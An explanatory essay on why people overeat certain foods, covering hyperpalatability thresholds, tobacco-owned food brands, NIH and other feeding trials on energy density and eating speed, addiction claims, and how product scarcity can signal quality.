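People still have to taste the food, which limits how many recipes anyone can test, so Patnaik's group has trained a model to predict panel results from a product's ingredients, nutrition, chemical compounds and photographs. Across 24 categories of plant-based food, the panel's favourite was among the model's top three picks 67% of the time, compared with 36% for random picks. The model predicts how people will judge food, much as a reward model predicts how they will judge a chatbot's replies, and it carries the same risk of selecting options that it wrongly rates highly. Its developers currently use it only to decide which products to send to human panels.

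Large companies have adopted some of these methods. Fast Company Middle East's *Oreo maker is using AI to develop new snack flavors* reports that Mondelez, which makes Oreos, has used AI in developing more than 70 items. According to NDTV's *How Oreo Is Using AI to Create New Flavours*, the company claims that products reach trials four to five times faster, though people still taste every recipe. *AI is taking over R&D* (Bambridge-Sutton, 2026) cites a consultancy's figure that about 90% of food and drink research leaders routinely use AI. The figure doesn't separate using AI to invent recipes from using it to summarize reports.

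### What makes a food hyperpalatable?

Popular books and documentaries have long described secret industry formulas for combining fat, sugar and salt. Scientists had no agreed numbers for such foods until Fazzino, Rohde and Sullivan (2019), in *Hyper-Palatable Foods*, proposed some. A food counts as hyperpalatable if it meets both thresholds in any row of this table:

| Group | First threshold | Second threshold | Typical foods |
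|---|---|---|---|
| Fat and sodium | More than 25% of calories from fat | At least 0.30% sodium by weight | Bacon, hot dogs, pizza |
| Fat and sugar | More than 20% of calories from fat | More than 20% of calories from sugar | Cake, ice cream, brownies |
| Carbohydrate and sodium | More than 40% of calories from carbohydrate | At least 0.20% sodium by weight | Crackers, pretzels, popcorn |

Carbohydrate here excludes sugar and fibre. The definition covers only solid food, so it doesn't apply to Dr Pepper.

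An imaginary 100-gram slice of pizza has 250 kcal, 10 grams of fat, 4 grams of sugar, 24 grams of other digestible carbohydrate and 0.6 grams of sodium. At 9 kcal per gram, fat supplies 90 kcal, or 36% of the calories, and sodium makes up 0.6% of the weight. The slice therefore qualifies in the fat-and-sodium group. It doesn't qualify in the fat-and-sugar group, because sugar supplies only 16 kcal, or about 6%. It also falls just short of the carbohydrate-and-sodium group, because the other carbohydrate supplies 96 kcal, or 38%.

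Fazzino and colleagues applied the thresholds to a U.S. government database that represents the American food supply. They report that 4,795 of its 7,757 foods, or 62%, were hyperpalatable, although their tables give 4,809. About 70% of the hyperpalatable foods were in the fat-and-sodium group. Almost half of the products labelled as having reduced or no fat, sugar, salt or calories also met the thresholds.

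The 62% is a share of database entries, not of the food people buy or eat. The database lists many foods several times, such as a chicken leg cooked with butter, margarine or olive oil. When the researchers grouped these versions together, 81% of the 478 resulting foods qualified in at least one version. But for 43% of the foods, at least seven in ten versions did not qualify, so whether a food qualifies often depends more on how it is prepared than on which food it is.

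### Do the thresholds measure palatability?

The researchers derived the thresholds from lists of foods that earlier articles had called palatable or rewarding, rather than from how much people like different foods. They found 14 suitable articles, which gave them 75 foods after they removed drinks and duplicates. They used nutrition software to find each food's composition. Two of the researchers then separately plotted the results, looked for clusters and noted the lowest values in each cluster. The three groups covered 70 of the 75 foods. The other five were high in sugar: jam, gummy bears, licorice, hard candy and fruit snacks. So the confectioner's sugary gel would not be hyperpalatable by this definition, however much people liked it.

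Fazzino and colleagues tested whether the definition picked out other foods with familiar descriptions. It captured 86% of fast and fried foods and 85% of sweets and desserts, but no fresh or raw fruit, meat or fish. The thresholds can therefore reproduce the usual categories, but this is weaker evidence that they identify especially palatable foods, because earlier researchers had used much the same categories to compile the lists. Fazzino and colleagues say that further work should test whether combining the ingredients makes the qualifying foods more palatable.

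Some of the results near the boundaries look arbitrary. Six hamburgers failed to qualify because their sodium was between 0.278% and 0.299%. A 100-gram hamburger at the top of that range has 299 milligrams of sodium and would need only one more milligram to qualify. Arugula, which few people would find irresistible, counts as a fat-and-sugar food. A 25-kcal serving needs only a little over 5 kcal from each, or about 0.6 grams of fat and 1.3 grams of sugar.

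Home cooking can also meet the thresholds. Sweet vegetables cooked with fat, such as carrots glazed with butter and sugar, made up 39% of the foods in the fat-and-sugar group. Almost half of all hyperpalatable foods had fewer than 2 kcal per gram. The classification therefore doesn't show that a company engineered a food, or that the food is ultra-processed or calorie-dense. It is still useful because researchers can apply one rule to thousands of foods and check whether the selected foods have anything else in common. Researchers need intake experiments to find out whether people eat more of these foods.

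### Did tobacco companies spread these foods?

From the 1980s, tobacco companies owned some of the largest US food companies. Philip Morris bought General Foods and Kraft, and R.J. Reynolds owned Nabisco. In *US tobacco companies selectively disseminated hyper-palatable foods into the US food system*, Fazzino, Jun and colleagues (2023) used industry documents to identify tobacco-owned brands, then compared 105 of those brands' foods with 587 others between 1988 and 2001. The tobacco-owned foods were 29% more likely to qualify as hyperpalatable for fat and sodium, and 80% more likely to qualify for carbohydrates and sodium. By 2018, both kinds of food were common whether or not a tobacco company had once owned the brand.

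The title attributes the difference to the tobacco companies' choices, but ownership was not random. A tobacco company looking for profitable brands might have bought ones that already sold salty snacks and processed meat. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare how products changed after each purchase with how similar products changed when tobacco companies did not buy them. The similarity in 2018 may have arisen because rivals copied successful recipes, or because they found similar ones by testing products on the same public.

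In *Tobacco Industry Contributions to the Development of Ultraprocessed Food*, Schmidt (2026) used internal company records to trace the development of Lunchables under Philip Morris. Schmidt found that an important reason Philip Morris bought food companies was to share research between its cigarette and food businesses. The company applied to Lunchables its "consumer-driven product development" approach, which optimized products for pleasure and appeal. It also drew on the strategy behind filtered Marlboro cigarettes to develop Low-Fat Lunchables, which it hoped would keep customers who were worried about childhood obesity.

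*How Big Tobacco Helped Shape the Design of Ultra-Processed Foods* (Colliver, 2026), a press release from Schmidt's university, reports that food designers working on the low-fat version struggled to make artificial fats taste good and turned to tobacco researchers who studied nicotine and flavour. The researchers recorded consumers' brain waves during sensory tests. By Moss's account, the low-fat trays still tasted inferior and failed, so better measurement of people's responses did not guarantee a recipe they would like.

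The records are good evidence of the company's intentions and methods, but they don't show how much those methods contributed to Lunchables' success. Lunchables were already in development when Philip Morris acquired them, and much of their appeal seems to have come from convenience and letting children assemble their own food. Schmidt serves as an expert witness for plaintiffs in litigation over infant formula. In Michigan Public's *Big tobacco hooked us on ultra-processed foods* (2026), a spokeswoman for the packaged-food industry told NPR that companies follow government safety standards and offer affordable products along with the information people need to choose.

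### Fat and carbohydrate together

Experiments that measure how rewarding people find food test the idea behind hyperpalatability more directly than the thresholds do. The best known is *Supra-additive effects of combining fat and carbohydrate on food reward*, which DiFeliceantonio and colleagues published in 2018. People lay in a brain scanner and bid money for snacks in an auction. Some snacks got their calories mainly from fat, some mainly from carbohydrate and some from both. People bid more for the snacks that combined the two, even though the researchers had matched all three kinds for calories, familiarity and liking. The combined snacks also activated reward circuits more than the other two kinds did, a result that Fazzino and colleagues cite.

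People would pay more for snacks with the combination, though they said they liked them no more than the others. A company that tested only for liking could miss this effect, but might detect it in sales. Bids for familiar snacks also reflect what people have learned from eating them, so the experiment doesn't show that the preference is inborn.

In a 2024 online study, Rogers and colleagues asked people to rate foods for pleasantness and for how much they wanted to eat them. Foods with a more even balance of calories from carbohydrate and fat scored higher on both, as did foods with a more intense taste. The researchers had also expected liking to rise with energy density and with the degree of industrial processing, but it rose with neither. Although participants rated foods they already knew and ate nothing during the study, the results count against the common assumption that people like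 ultra-processed foods more because they are ultra-processed.

Both studies support the idea that some combinations are more rewarding than their parts, but neither tested the three thresholds. Two of the three groups depend on sodium, which neither study focused on, and none covers fat with starch unless the food also has enough salt or sugar. Unsalted bread with unsalted butter, for example, would combine fat and carbohydrate without being hyperpalatable by the definition. A more direct test would have people taste versions of the same food with different amounts of each ingredient, and check whether liking or willingness to pay rises sharply around the thresholds.

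### Are these foods supernormal stimuli?

Some writers compare engineered food to a *supernormal stimulus*, an exaggerated imitation that triggers a stronger response than the natural thing it resembles. The term comes from the work of the Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. Tinbergen found that they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head.

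The comparison shows how a response that evolved in one setting can go wrong when someone can manufacture the cue, but it fits hyperpalatable food less well in other ways. A gull chick pecks soon after hatching, while people learn to like many flavours by eating and digesting foods. It is also hard to say which natural food a pizza exaggerates. And past the bliss point, making a product sweeter doesn't make people like it more, so exaggeration works only within limits.

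The most important difference is that the red rod gives the chick no food, while a pizza supplies the energy that its fat and starch lead people to expect. If eating pizza often is bad for someone, it is because they no longer need so much of what it provides. Gummy bears are more like the rod, because they offer the sweetness of fruit without any fruit, but they are among the five foods that the definition of hyperpalatability leaves out.

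## Do people overeat these foods because they like them more?

If people overeat pizza because it is unusually pleasant, they should rate it as more pleasant than the foods they eat less of. Unlike auctions and online ratings, feeding trials measure how much people eat, so they can test this if the researchers also ask how pleasant each meal was and how hungry or full people feel. In several such trials, people ate hundreds more calories a day on one diet than on another they liked about as much.

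### Five hundred extra calories a day

The best-known trial is the hospital-ward study at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) whose meals Brunstrom and colleagues later reanalyzed. Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) reported the original results in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*. The 20 participants ate 508 more calories a day during two weeks on the ultra-processed diet than during two weeks on the unprocessed one, although the meals, as served, had similar amounts of calories, fat, sugar, sodium and fibre. The reanalysis found a smaller gap because it left out drinks and snacks. Participants gained 0.9 kg on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one. They were slightly overweight on average to begin with, so the extra food probably did them no good, if weight stands in for health.

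On a 100-point scale, participants rated the ultra-processed meals 4.8 points more pleasant, with a standard error of 3.1 points. A difference that small could easily arise by chance (p = 0.13), and Hall and colleagues took it as a sign that better taste did not cause the extra eating. But with only 20 people, the true difference could plausibly lie between about 2 points in favour of the unprocessed meals and 11 points in favour of the ultra-processed ones. This suggests that people didn't find the ultra-processed food dramatically nicer, but it doesn't show that they liked the two diets equally.

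Ratings of hunger, fullness, satisfaction and capacity to eat differed by less than 3 points, and none of these differences was significant either. The researchers had adjusted the ratings for the number of calories people ate, so similar scores suggest that a calorie was about as filling on one diet as on the other. They don't directly show how full people felt after a larger meal compared with a smaller one.

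*Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* points out that early explanations of overeating held that these foods were unnaturally appealing but did little to satisfy people, and that the trial confirmed neither claim. The trial did find that people ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by 7.4 grams or 17 calories a minute, and those whose eating sped up most tended to increase their intake most (a correlation of 0.45). Excluding drinks, the ultra-processed food was also almost twice as energy-dense. The diets had equal energy density only when the researchers counted drinks, which they had used to add fibre to the ultra-processed diet and which do little to make people feel full.

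Protein may have contributed too. Participants ate almost exactly the same amount of protein on both diets, as would be expected if people eat until they get enough protein. The ultra-processed diet had slightly less protein per calorie, so reaching the same amount took more food. Hall and colleagues calculated that this could account for at most half of the gap. *Short-term effects of high-protein, lower-carbohydrate ultra-processed foods on human energy balance* tested a much larger difference in protein over 54 hours. The 21 participants ate two equally palatable ultra-processed diets, one with 30% of its calories from protein and the other with 13%. They ate 196 fewer calories a day on the high-protein diet, but still took in 18% more energy than they used.

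The 508-calorie gap also nearly disappeared on one day each week, when participants stayed in a sealed room where researchers measured how much energy they used. On those days they got a fixed menu that they didn't see at other times, and they ate 2,651 calories on the ultra-processed diet and 2,627 on the unprocessed one. Either the room or the menu caused this change, so the gap can't be a fixed property of ultra-processed food.

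### Four diets that separate the causes

After an analysis of 1,635 meals from the ward trial, energy density and hyperpalatable food became the main suspected causes of overeating. A second NIH trial was designed to separate their effects from each other and from those of processing. Participants ate four diets for a week each, in varying order. The diets had similar amounts of carbohydrate, fat, protein, fibre, sugar and sodium. Foods counted as hyperpalatable if they met the paired-ingredient thresholds described earlier.

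| Diet | Calories from ultra-processed food | Calories from hyperpalatable food | Energy density without drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0% | 53% | 0.99 kcal/g |
| Ultra-processed, dense, more hyperpalatable | 88% | 74% | 1.95 kcal/g |
| Ultra-processed, dense, less hyperpalatable | 80% | 56% | 1.90 kcal/g |
| Ultra-processed, light, less hyperpalatable | 81% | 55% | 1.01 kcal/g |

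Hall, in *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*, presented unpublished results from the first 18 participants, half the planned number. The slides give four gaps in daily intake, of about 1,000, 630, 200 and 170 calories. In an interview with Bonnie Liebman of *Nutrition Action*, Hall explained that people ate about 1,000 more calories a day on the dense diet with more hyperpalatable food than on the minimally processed diet. The other three gaps add up to 1,000, so they are most likely the steps from one of these diets to the other:

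- about 200 fewer calories when the diet stayed dense but had less hyperpalatable food
- about 630 fewer when energy density fell as well
- about 170 fewer when the researchers also replaced the ultra-processed food.

This reading fits Hall's other remarks to Liebman, that people still overate on the dense diet with less hyperpalatable food but not on the light ultra-processed one. The 200 and the 170 could conceivably be swapped, but that would matter little because neither was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and p = 0.11), while the 630 was very unlikely to be due to chance.

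Neither pleasantness nor appetite ratings differed significantly among the four diets. Like the 2019 trial, this one was small and could have missed modest differences. But if liking were the main cause of a 1,000-calorie gap, we would expect people to have liked some diets noticeably more than others.

The results are less informative about hyperpalatability than about energy density. The researchers nearly halved the density, but the diets "low" in hyperpalatable food still got 56% of their calories from it, down from 74%. The smaller drop in intake may therefore partly reflect a smaller change in the food. Even the minimally processed diet got 53% of its calories from hyperpalatable food, because ordinary cooking can also meet the thresholds.

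The trial ended in August 2025 with 66 people enrolled, according to *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*, its entry in the US trials registry. As of May 2026, the entry showed no results and had not changed since August 2025. The full data could change the smaller gaps considerably.

### Softer food and faster eating

Eating speed did not differ significantly in the interim results either, so it probably doesn't explain the 630 calories. A Dutch trial shows that speed can affect how much people eat when energy density stays the same. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (Forde, Heuven and colleagues, 2025), 41 adults ate two diets for two weeks each, both about 95% ultra-processed. One diet used foods with textures that people eat quickly, and the other used foods that take longer to eat. The researchers didn't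 tell anyone how fast to eat. Participants thought the study was about types of protein, and only four guessed that it concerned texture or speed.

Eating rates differed by 43% on average, and people ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slow diet. Thirty-seven of the 41 participants ate less on it, and the gap did not shrink over the two weeks. Yet participants rated both diets about 70 out of 100 for liking and were equally satisfied with them. Appetite ratings before and after meals differed between the diets by 5 points at most. People therefore seem able to feel about as full on several hundred fewer calories a day.

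People did eat more at meals they liked more, but this was equally true of both diets, and the gap was still 365 calories after the researchers adjusted for liking. Fat is a more serious complication. It made up 33% of the calories in the fast diet and 22% in the slow diet, and adjusting for the fat served reduced the gap to 310 calories. It is also unclear whether eating less benefited these participants, who were mostly of normal weight. They lost 0.43 kg of body fat on the slow diet, but their weight did not differ between the diets.

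A smaller trial by some of the same researchers had a weaker result. Van Bruinessen, Heuven and colleagues (2026), in *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake*, changed the texture of breakfasts and dinners for 20 people over 11 days and gave everyone the same fixed lunch. On the diet meant to slow eating, people ate 32% more slowly and ate 6% less food by weight, but they did not eat significantly fewer calories.

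Ultra-processed food is often soft, so an effect of texture could easily be mistaken for an effect of processing. O'Neill (2026), in *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, describes a Singapore experiment by Teo and colleagues that separated the two. Fifty people ate four lunches on different days, covering each combination of soft or hard and ultra-processed or minimally processed. The soft ultra-processed lunch included instant mashed potato, the hard ultra-processed lunch included potato waffle fries, and the soft minimally processed lunch included homemade mash. People ate 21–26% less of the hard meals. The largest gap, about 300 calories, was between the soft ultra-processed lunch and the hard minimally processed one.

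O'Neill also covers a Japanese trial by Hamano and colleagues in which nine overweight men ate 814 more calories a day during a week of ultra-processed food than on the comparison diet, and chewed less for each calorie. Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, points out that the comparison diet gave the men about 15 grams more fibre a day, and of a different kind. Fibre may have affected how much they chewed and how full they felt.

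### The sense of having eaten enough

These results suggest that the main error may be in people's sense of having eaten enough. When van Bruinessen and colleagues asked people why they had stopped eating, 60% of the answers were "I was full", and only about 12% were that the food no longer appealed. If people eat until they feel full, they will report similar fullness after any meal, but the number of calories needed to reach that point will differ between foods. We should therefore expect similar fullness ratings when the feeling misleads people about calories.

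In the 2019 trial, people ate an average of 48 calories a minute of ultra-processed food and 31 of unprocessed food, according to van Bruinessen and colleagues. At those rates, a 15-minute meal would come to 720 calories of ultra-processed food or 465 of unprocessed food, a difference of 255. The actual difference averaged about 170 calories a meal, so people don't stop just because a certain amount of time has passed. The reanalysis of their meal choices showed that they don't stop at a fixed weight of food either. Fullness seems to respond to calories, but not enough to offset a large change in calorie density or texture.

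Pleasure may still contribute to overeating in ways the ratings don't capture. Forde and colleagues had people rate their liking after a single bite, which can't show how long a food stays pleasant during a meal. Sensory-specific satiety might set in more slowly for some foods than for others. The brain-scanner auction also suggested that a person could want another helping of a food without rating it any higher.

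If fullness is the judgment that fails, the general argument about optimization needs some adjustment. Fullness seems to meet the first two conditions. Chewing and bulk go with calories in many ordinary foods, and a manufacturer can make a food softer and denser without making it less filling per bite. It is less clear that companies kept these foods *because* people took longer to feel full, and feeding trials can't settle this because they only test how a food affects the people who eat it. The companies' tasting panels measured liking. Companies could still have favored less filling foods by keeping what sold well, since people who eat more before they are full run out sooner and buy more. Or they may have chosen soft, dense foods for other reasons, such as cost. Hall and colleagues estimated that a week's ingredients for 2,000 calories a day cost $106 for the ultra-processed meals and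 $151 for the unprocessed ones.

### Does processing itself matter?

Energy density and texture could explain much of the extra eating without any special effect of industrial processing. Forde, also a co-author of the 2019 trial, takes roughly this view. The University of Liverpool's *Experts highlight limits of evidence from ultraprocessed food trials* (2026) describes a paper in which he and other researchers attribute the harms seen in trials to soft texture, high calorie density, saturated fat, salt, and a lack of fibre and protein, which can affect health however processed a food is.

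Hall's view has shifted in a similar way. He told Liebman that additives don't seem very important for overeating, because people did not overeat on the light ultra-processed diet even though it contained many dyes, preservatives and emulsifiers. IFT's *Probing the Gray Areas of UPF Research* reports his argument that researchers should look beyond the "ultra-processed" label and study formulation, texture, energy density and speed of eating.

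A trial in young adults also found no general effect of processing, though it measured how much people ate after each diet rather than during it. *The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) fed 27 people aged 18 to 25 a diet that was 81% ultra-processed for two weeks and one with no ultra-processed food for another two. The researchers matched the diets for nutrients and energy density, and set the calories to keep participants' weight stable. After each diet, participants ate as much as they liked from a buffet. Overall, the preceding diet made no significant difference to how much they ate or to how much of it was ultra-processed. Those aged 18 to 21 ate more after the ultra-processed diet, while those aged 22 to 25 did not. The researchers treated this age comparison as exploratory, and a larger trial is needed to confirm it.

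The buffet result means two weeks of ultra-processed food did not generally leave people with a bigger appetite. It doesn't measure how much they would have eaten during those two weeks if they had been free to choose.

Processing could still affect health in ways unrelated to how much people eat. Louie reviews a Copenhagen trial in which 43 men gained more weight on an ultra-processed diet, whether the researchers gave them adequate or excess calories. But that diet had about twice as much saturated fat per calorie, twenty times as much added sugar and a quarter of the fibre, so Louie thinks poor nutrition is a more likely cause than processing. *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge* (Dolan, 2026) describes a more closely matched comparison, published that year in *Nature Metabolism*, in which an ultra-processed meal raised insulin substantially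 more than a whole-food meal with nearly identical nutrients. Nutrient labels would not have predicted this difference, although the insulin response to one meal doesn't measure overeating or long-term health.

Observational studies add some support for an effect on health. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre says that people who eat more ultra-processed food have higher risks of heart disease and death, even after researchers adjust for sugar, saturated fat, salt and fibre. These studies follow people for far longer than a ward trial can, but people who eat a lot of ultra-processed food may differ from others in ways the adjustments miss.

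### Do the effects last?

The NIH trial tested each diet for only two weeks, and Ludwig, Astrup and colleagues argued in *Ultra-processed food and obesity* (2019) that its results might be temporary. Bodies resist changes in weight, and in earlier trials, lowering energy density reduced intake only at first. They also pointed out that intake on the ultra-processed diet had already begun to fall.

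Daily intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 calories with each day, compared with about 8 on the unprocessed diet. Hall and colleagues still found a gap of 459 calories in the final week of each diet. If the gap had kept narrowing at the same rate, it would have closed after about five weeks. Two weeks of data can't show whether that would have happened, and the difference between the two trends was of borderline significance (p = 0.051). Forde and colleagues saw no such narrowing, but their trial didn't run any longer.

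Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight*, extended the comparison to eight weeks on each diet. They delivered food to 55 overweight adults in England, 50 of them women, who ate as much as they wanted at home. Both diets followed British guidelines for healthy eating. Participants lost 2.06% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. They reported eating 327 fewer calories a day on the minimally processed diet.

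Liking is a plausible part of the explanation in this trial. Participants rated the minimally processed diet lower for flavour, delivery and preparation, although their overall ratings of the two diets did not differ significantly. The minimally processed diet was also less energy-dense, so the trial can't separate the effect of taste from that of energy density. Ten people withdrew while eating the minimally processed diet and none withdrew while eating the ultra-processed one, but people lost less weight on the ultra-processed diet. Other health measures were mixed, with LDL cholesterol falling more on the ultra-processed diet and triglycerides falling more on the minimally processed one.

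Marion Nestle, a nutrition scholar, saw the trial as an answer to critics of short studies. Her article *Ultra-processed diets promote excess calorie consumption* (2025) describes the result as similar to that of the 2019 trial but smaller. Louie objects to the phrase "excess calorie consumption" because people who are losing weight are not eating to excess. The objection is fair for this trial, but not for the 2019 one, where people gained weight. The difference in weight at week eight also doesn't prove that people were still eating different amounts by then, because it could have arisen in the first few weeks.

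Ludwig (2026) concludes that the evidence does not establish that ultra-processed food causes obesity. Harvard Magazine's *Is Ultraprocessed Food Really That Bad?* quotes Ludwig as calling the evidence "threadbare". Long trials that supply all of people's food would be very expensive, and trials that only advise people to change their diets have not been an adequate substitute. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* found no reliable effect on weight in trials that tried to teach people to eat less ultra-processed food. In two of these trials, the groups ate similar amounts of it.

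The other dispute concerns *carry-over*, meaning any effect of the first diet that persists into the second. Participants in the 2019 trial switched diets without a break. In a different ward trial by Hall's group, which compared a low-carbohydrate diet with a low-fat one, the order of the diets had a larger effect on intake than the diets themselves. *Physiologic Adaptation to Macronutrient Change Distorts Findings from Short Dietary Trials*, a reanalysis of that trial, found that people ate 1,164 fewer calories a day on the low-carbohydrate diet if it came first than if it came second. On the low-fat diet, they ate more if it came first.

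Hall's group checked both trials in a reply, *Diet order affects energy balance in randomized crossover feeding studies* (Sciarrillo, Guo and colleagues, 2023). They also found a large effect of order in the low-carbohydrate trial, but none in the ultra-processed one. They suggest that the gut may have adapted to very large differences in fibre and food weight between the low-carbohydrate and low-fat diets. The ultra-processed and unprocessed diets had similar amounts of fibre. The reply makes it unlikely that carry-over produced the 508-calorie gap, although a trial with ten people in each order can't rule out a smaller effect. Dicken and colleagues still found that order mattered in their trial, even with a four-week break between diets. When they compared only the first diet each person ate, the difference in weight loss rose from about 1 percentage point to 1.9.

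### Are these foods addictive?

Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt go further than saying that people misjudge when they are full. They argue that companies have engineered ultra-processed foods to be addictive, a view they had earlier developed through a comparison with tobacco. In *Beyond False Dichotomies in Ultra-Processed Food Policy*, they defend this view and reject the suggestion that their concern competes with the goal of improving people's diets. Others doubt that pleasure is the problem at all. *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?* (2026), written after a lawsuit over "hyper-palatable" foods, calls for a framework centred on how food affects metabolism.

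Addiction usually involves craving, loss of control and carrying on despite harm, so eating 500 extra calories is not enough to show it. Of the trials described here, the British one comes closest to measuring addiction. After eight weeks, participants' control over cravings had improved by about 12 points more on the minimally processed diet than on the ultra-processed one. On the minimally processed diet, they also found it easier to resist a food they craved and had weaker cravings for savoury food, though the difference for sweet food was not quite significant. These findings fit the idea that ultra-processed food sustains cravings, but control over cravings improved significantly on both diets, and a questionnaire about cravings is not enough to diagnose an addiction.

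The interim NIH results are evidence against the broadest claim, that ultra-processing itself makes people lose control, because people did not overeat on the light ultra-processed diet. They don't rule out that particular foods are addictive, since even that diet got 55% of its calories from hyperpalatable food. The trials also report averages for small groups of volunteers, most of whom may never have had trouble controlling what they eat. If only a minority of people become addicted to certain foods, researchers would have to recruit those people and test whether they keep seeking the foods when doing so has a downside for them.

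## When is scarcity a sign that something is worth having?

Sweetness and fullness come from the food a person is eating. People also judge goods by how hard they are to get, which depends on other buyers and the seller. A traveller who finds one room left at a hotel can take that as a sign that the hotel is good only if good hotels fill up more often than bad ones.

The strength of the inference depends on how much more often. Suppose half of all new video games are good, and 60% of the good ones sell out in their first week, compared with 20% of the bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a sold-out game is good is

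$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.75$$

Now suppose publishers ship so few copies that 95% of good games and 90% of bad ones sell out. The chance that a sold-out game is good drops to about 51%. The shortage is real, but selling out is no longer much evidence that a game is good.

### Demand, supply and deadlines

*Scarcity tactics in marketing* (Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of scarcity, caused by other buyers' demand, limited supply and limited time. A shopper can infer something different from each.

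High demand is evidence that other people thought the product worth buying. *Creating Sales with Stock-outs* (Debo and van Ryzin, 2009) argues that this evidence matters most for products such as new video games, because reviews give only a general sense of their quality. But buyers may also be copying one another. If two people choose a game for its cover and a thousand others copy them, the sell-out reflects only two people's opinions.

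A limited edition doesn't have to be popular to attract buyers, who may want it because few other people will own one. Barton and colleagues cite a principle attributed to Ferrari that the company should make one car fewer than the market wants. A buyer who wants to stand out is paying partly for scarcity, whether or not the car is any better.

Anyone who orders before a deadline can have the product, however many other people want it, so a deadline is poor evidence of quality or popularity. A genuine deadline still gives people a reason to decide sooner, and low stock can too. Suppose a traveller would be $30 better off with a certain room and thinks there is a 40% chance of losing it overnight. Waiting costs $12 on average, so it makes sense only if another evening of comparing hotels is likely to save more than that.

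### The cookie-jar experiment

The main psychological account of scarcity is *commodity theory*, which Brock proposed in 1968. It holds that "any commodity will be valued to the extent that it is unavailable", where a commodity is anything useful that one person can pass to another. The theory covers all three kinds of scarcity but does not explain how unavailability raises value. Barton and colleagues describe more specific theories. People may want to conform to what others buy, to own something unusual, or to avoid regretting a missed chance. According to *reactance theory*, people want an option more when they feel they are losing the freedom to choose it. Any of these motives could make a scarce product more attractive even if its scarcity were no evidence of quality.

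Lynn's 1991 meta-analysis of experiments found a correlation of only 0.12 between scarcity and perceived value. The results varied more between studies than chance would explain.

*Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value* (Worchel, Lee and Adewole, 1975), the best-known of these experiments, analyzed ratings from 134 female students who each tasted a chocolate chip cookie from a glass jar. Some students saw a jar with two cookies throughout, and others saw one with ten. For the rest, a second experimenter swapped the jar for a fuller or emptier one. He explained either that there had been a mix-up or that his own participants were eating more, or fewer, cookies than he had expected.

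| What the student saw | Desire to eat more (1 = very much, 9 = not at all) | Suggested price per pound |
|---|---|---|
| Ten cookies, then two because others ate more than expected | 2.6 | 66 cents |
| Ten cookies, then two after a mix-up | 3.5 | 57 cents |
| Two cookies throughout | 4.2 | 51 cents |
| Ten cookies throughout | 5.6 | 46 cents |
| Two cookies, then ten after a mix-up | 6.5 | 46 cents |
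| Two cookies, then ten because others ate fewer than expected | 7.0 | 38 cents |

The researchers also told students that either many or few people had yet to take part, and the table averages over these two versions. Students wanted more cookies when there were two in the jar than when there were ten, and most of all when demand from other people had caused the shortage. But they did not rate the scarce cookies as tasting significantly better. The brain-scanner auction of snacks showed a similar gap between wanting and liking.

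Most of the effect doesn't seem to have come from information about the cookies. Students couldn't learn how good a cookie was from a mix-up, yet the mix-up accounts for about two of the three points between the top row and the row with ten cookies throughout. Only the remaining point could reflect what students inferred from other people's appetites.

Worchel and colleagues then repeated four of the conditions with 66 students and questioned them closely afterward. Thirteen had guessed the hypothesis, and their ratings tended to go the opposite way. With everyone included, scarcity had no significant effect. Without those 13, the original pattern returned, although the difference in desire for the cookies between students who saw two throughout and those who saw ten throughout was only marginally significant. The researchers dropped six of the 18 students in the condition where the jar was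 refilled because others had eaten little, but only one of the 16 who saw ten cookies throughout. Removing people for what they say after an experiment can bias the comparison, so this replication only weakly supports the first result.

### How a shortage can signal quality

In *The Making of a "Hot Product"*, Stock and Balachander (2005) ask why a seller would create a shortage on purpose when it could make more money by raising the price. In their mathematical model, the seller and some customers know how good the product is. The other customers don't, but they can take a shortage as a sign that better-informed people have bought it. Papanastasiou, Bakshi and Savva (2015), in *Scarcity Strategies Under Quasi-Bayesian Social Learning*, point out that this works only if uninformed customers can't see whether the informed ones bought the product and can't ask them. That seems unlikely for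 a heavily publicized gadget.

A shortage is an honest signal only if sellers of poor products would lose by imitating it. Balachander, Liu and Stock (2009), in *An Empirical Analysis of Scarcity Strategies in the Automobile Industry*, state the condition formally. In simplified notation, where $\Pi_L$ is the profit of a low-quality seller, it is

$$\Pi_L(\text{copying the good seller's price and shortage}) \;\le\; \Pi_L(\text{being recognized as low quality})$$

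An imaginary lamp market with no informed customers shows how the condition can hold. A hundred people would each pay $100 for a lamp they believed was good and $60 for one they believed was poor. A good lamp costs $50 to make and a poor one costs $40. A seller known to make poor lamps sells 100 of them at $60 and makes a profit of $2,000.

If the good seller offered 100 lamps at $100, the poor seller could do the same and earn $6,000, so customers would have no reason to trust the price. If the good seller makes only 33, the poor seller would earn $1,980 by copying this, slightly less than it would earn if customers knew its lamps were poor. The good seller earns $1,650, which is more than the $1,000 it would earn by selling 100 lamps to customers who thought the lamps were poor. Customers can therefore infer that a $100 lamp in short supply is a good one.

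Each lost sale at $100 costs the good seller $50 in profit and the poor seller $60. Bandyopadhyay, Dong and Qin (2018), in *A Signaling Theory of Limited Supply*, likewise find that lost sales cost a high-quality firm less profit than a low-quality one. The signal depends on those sales really being lost. If a seller could post a false stock notice and keep selling, it would avoid the cost, and the shortage would no longer distinguish good lamps from poor ones.

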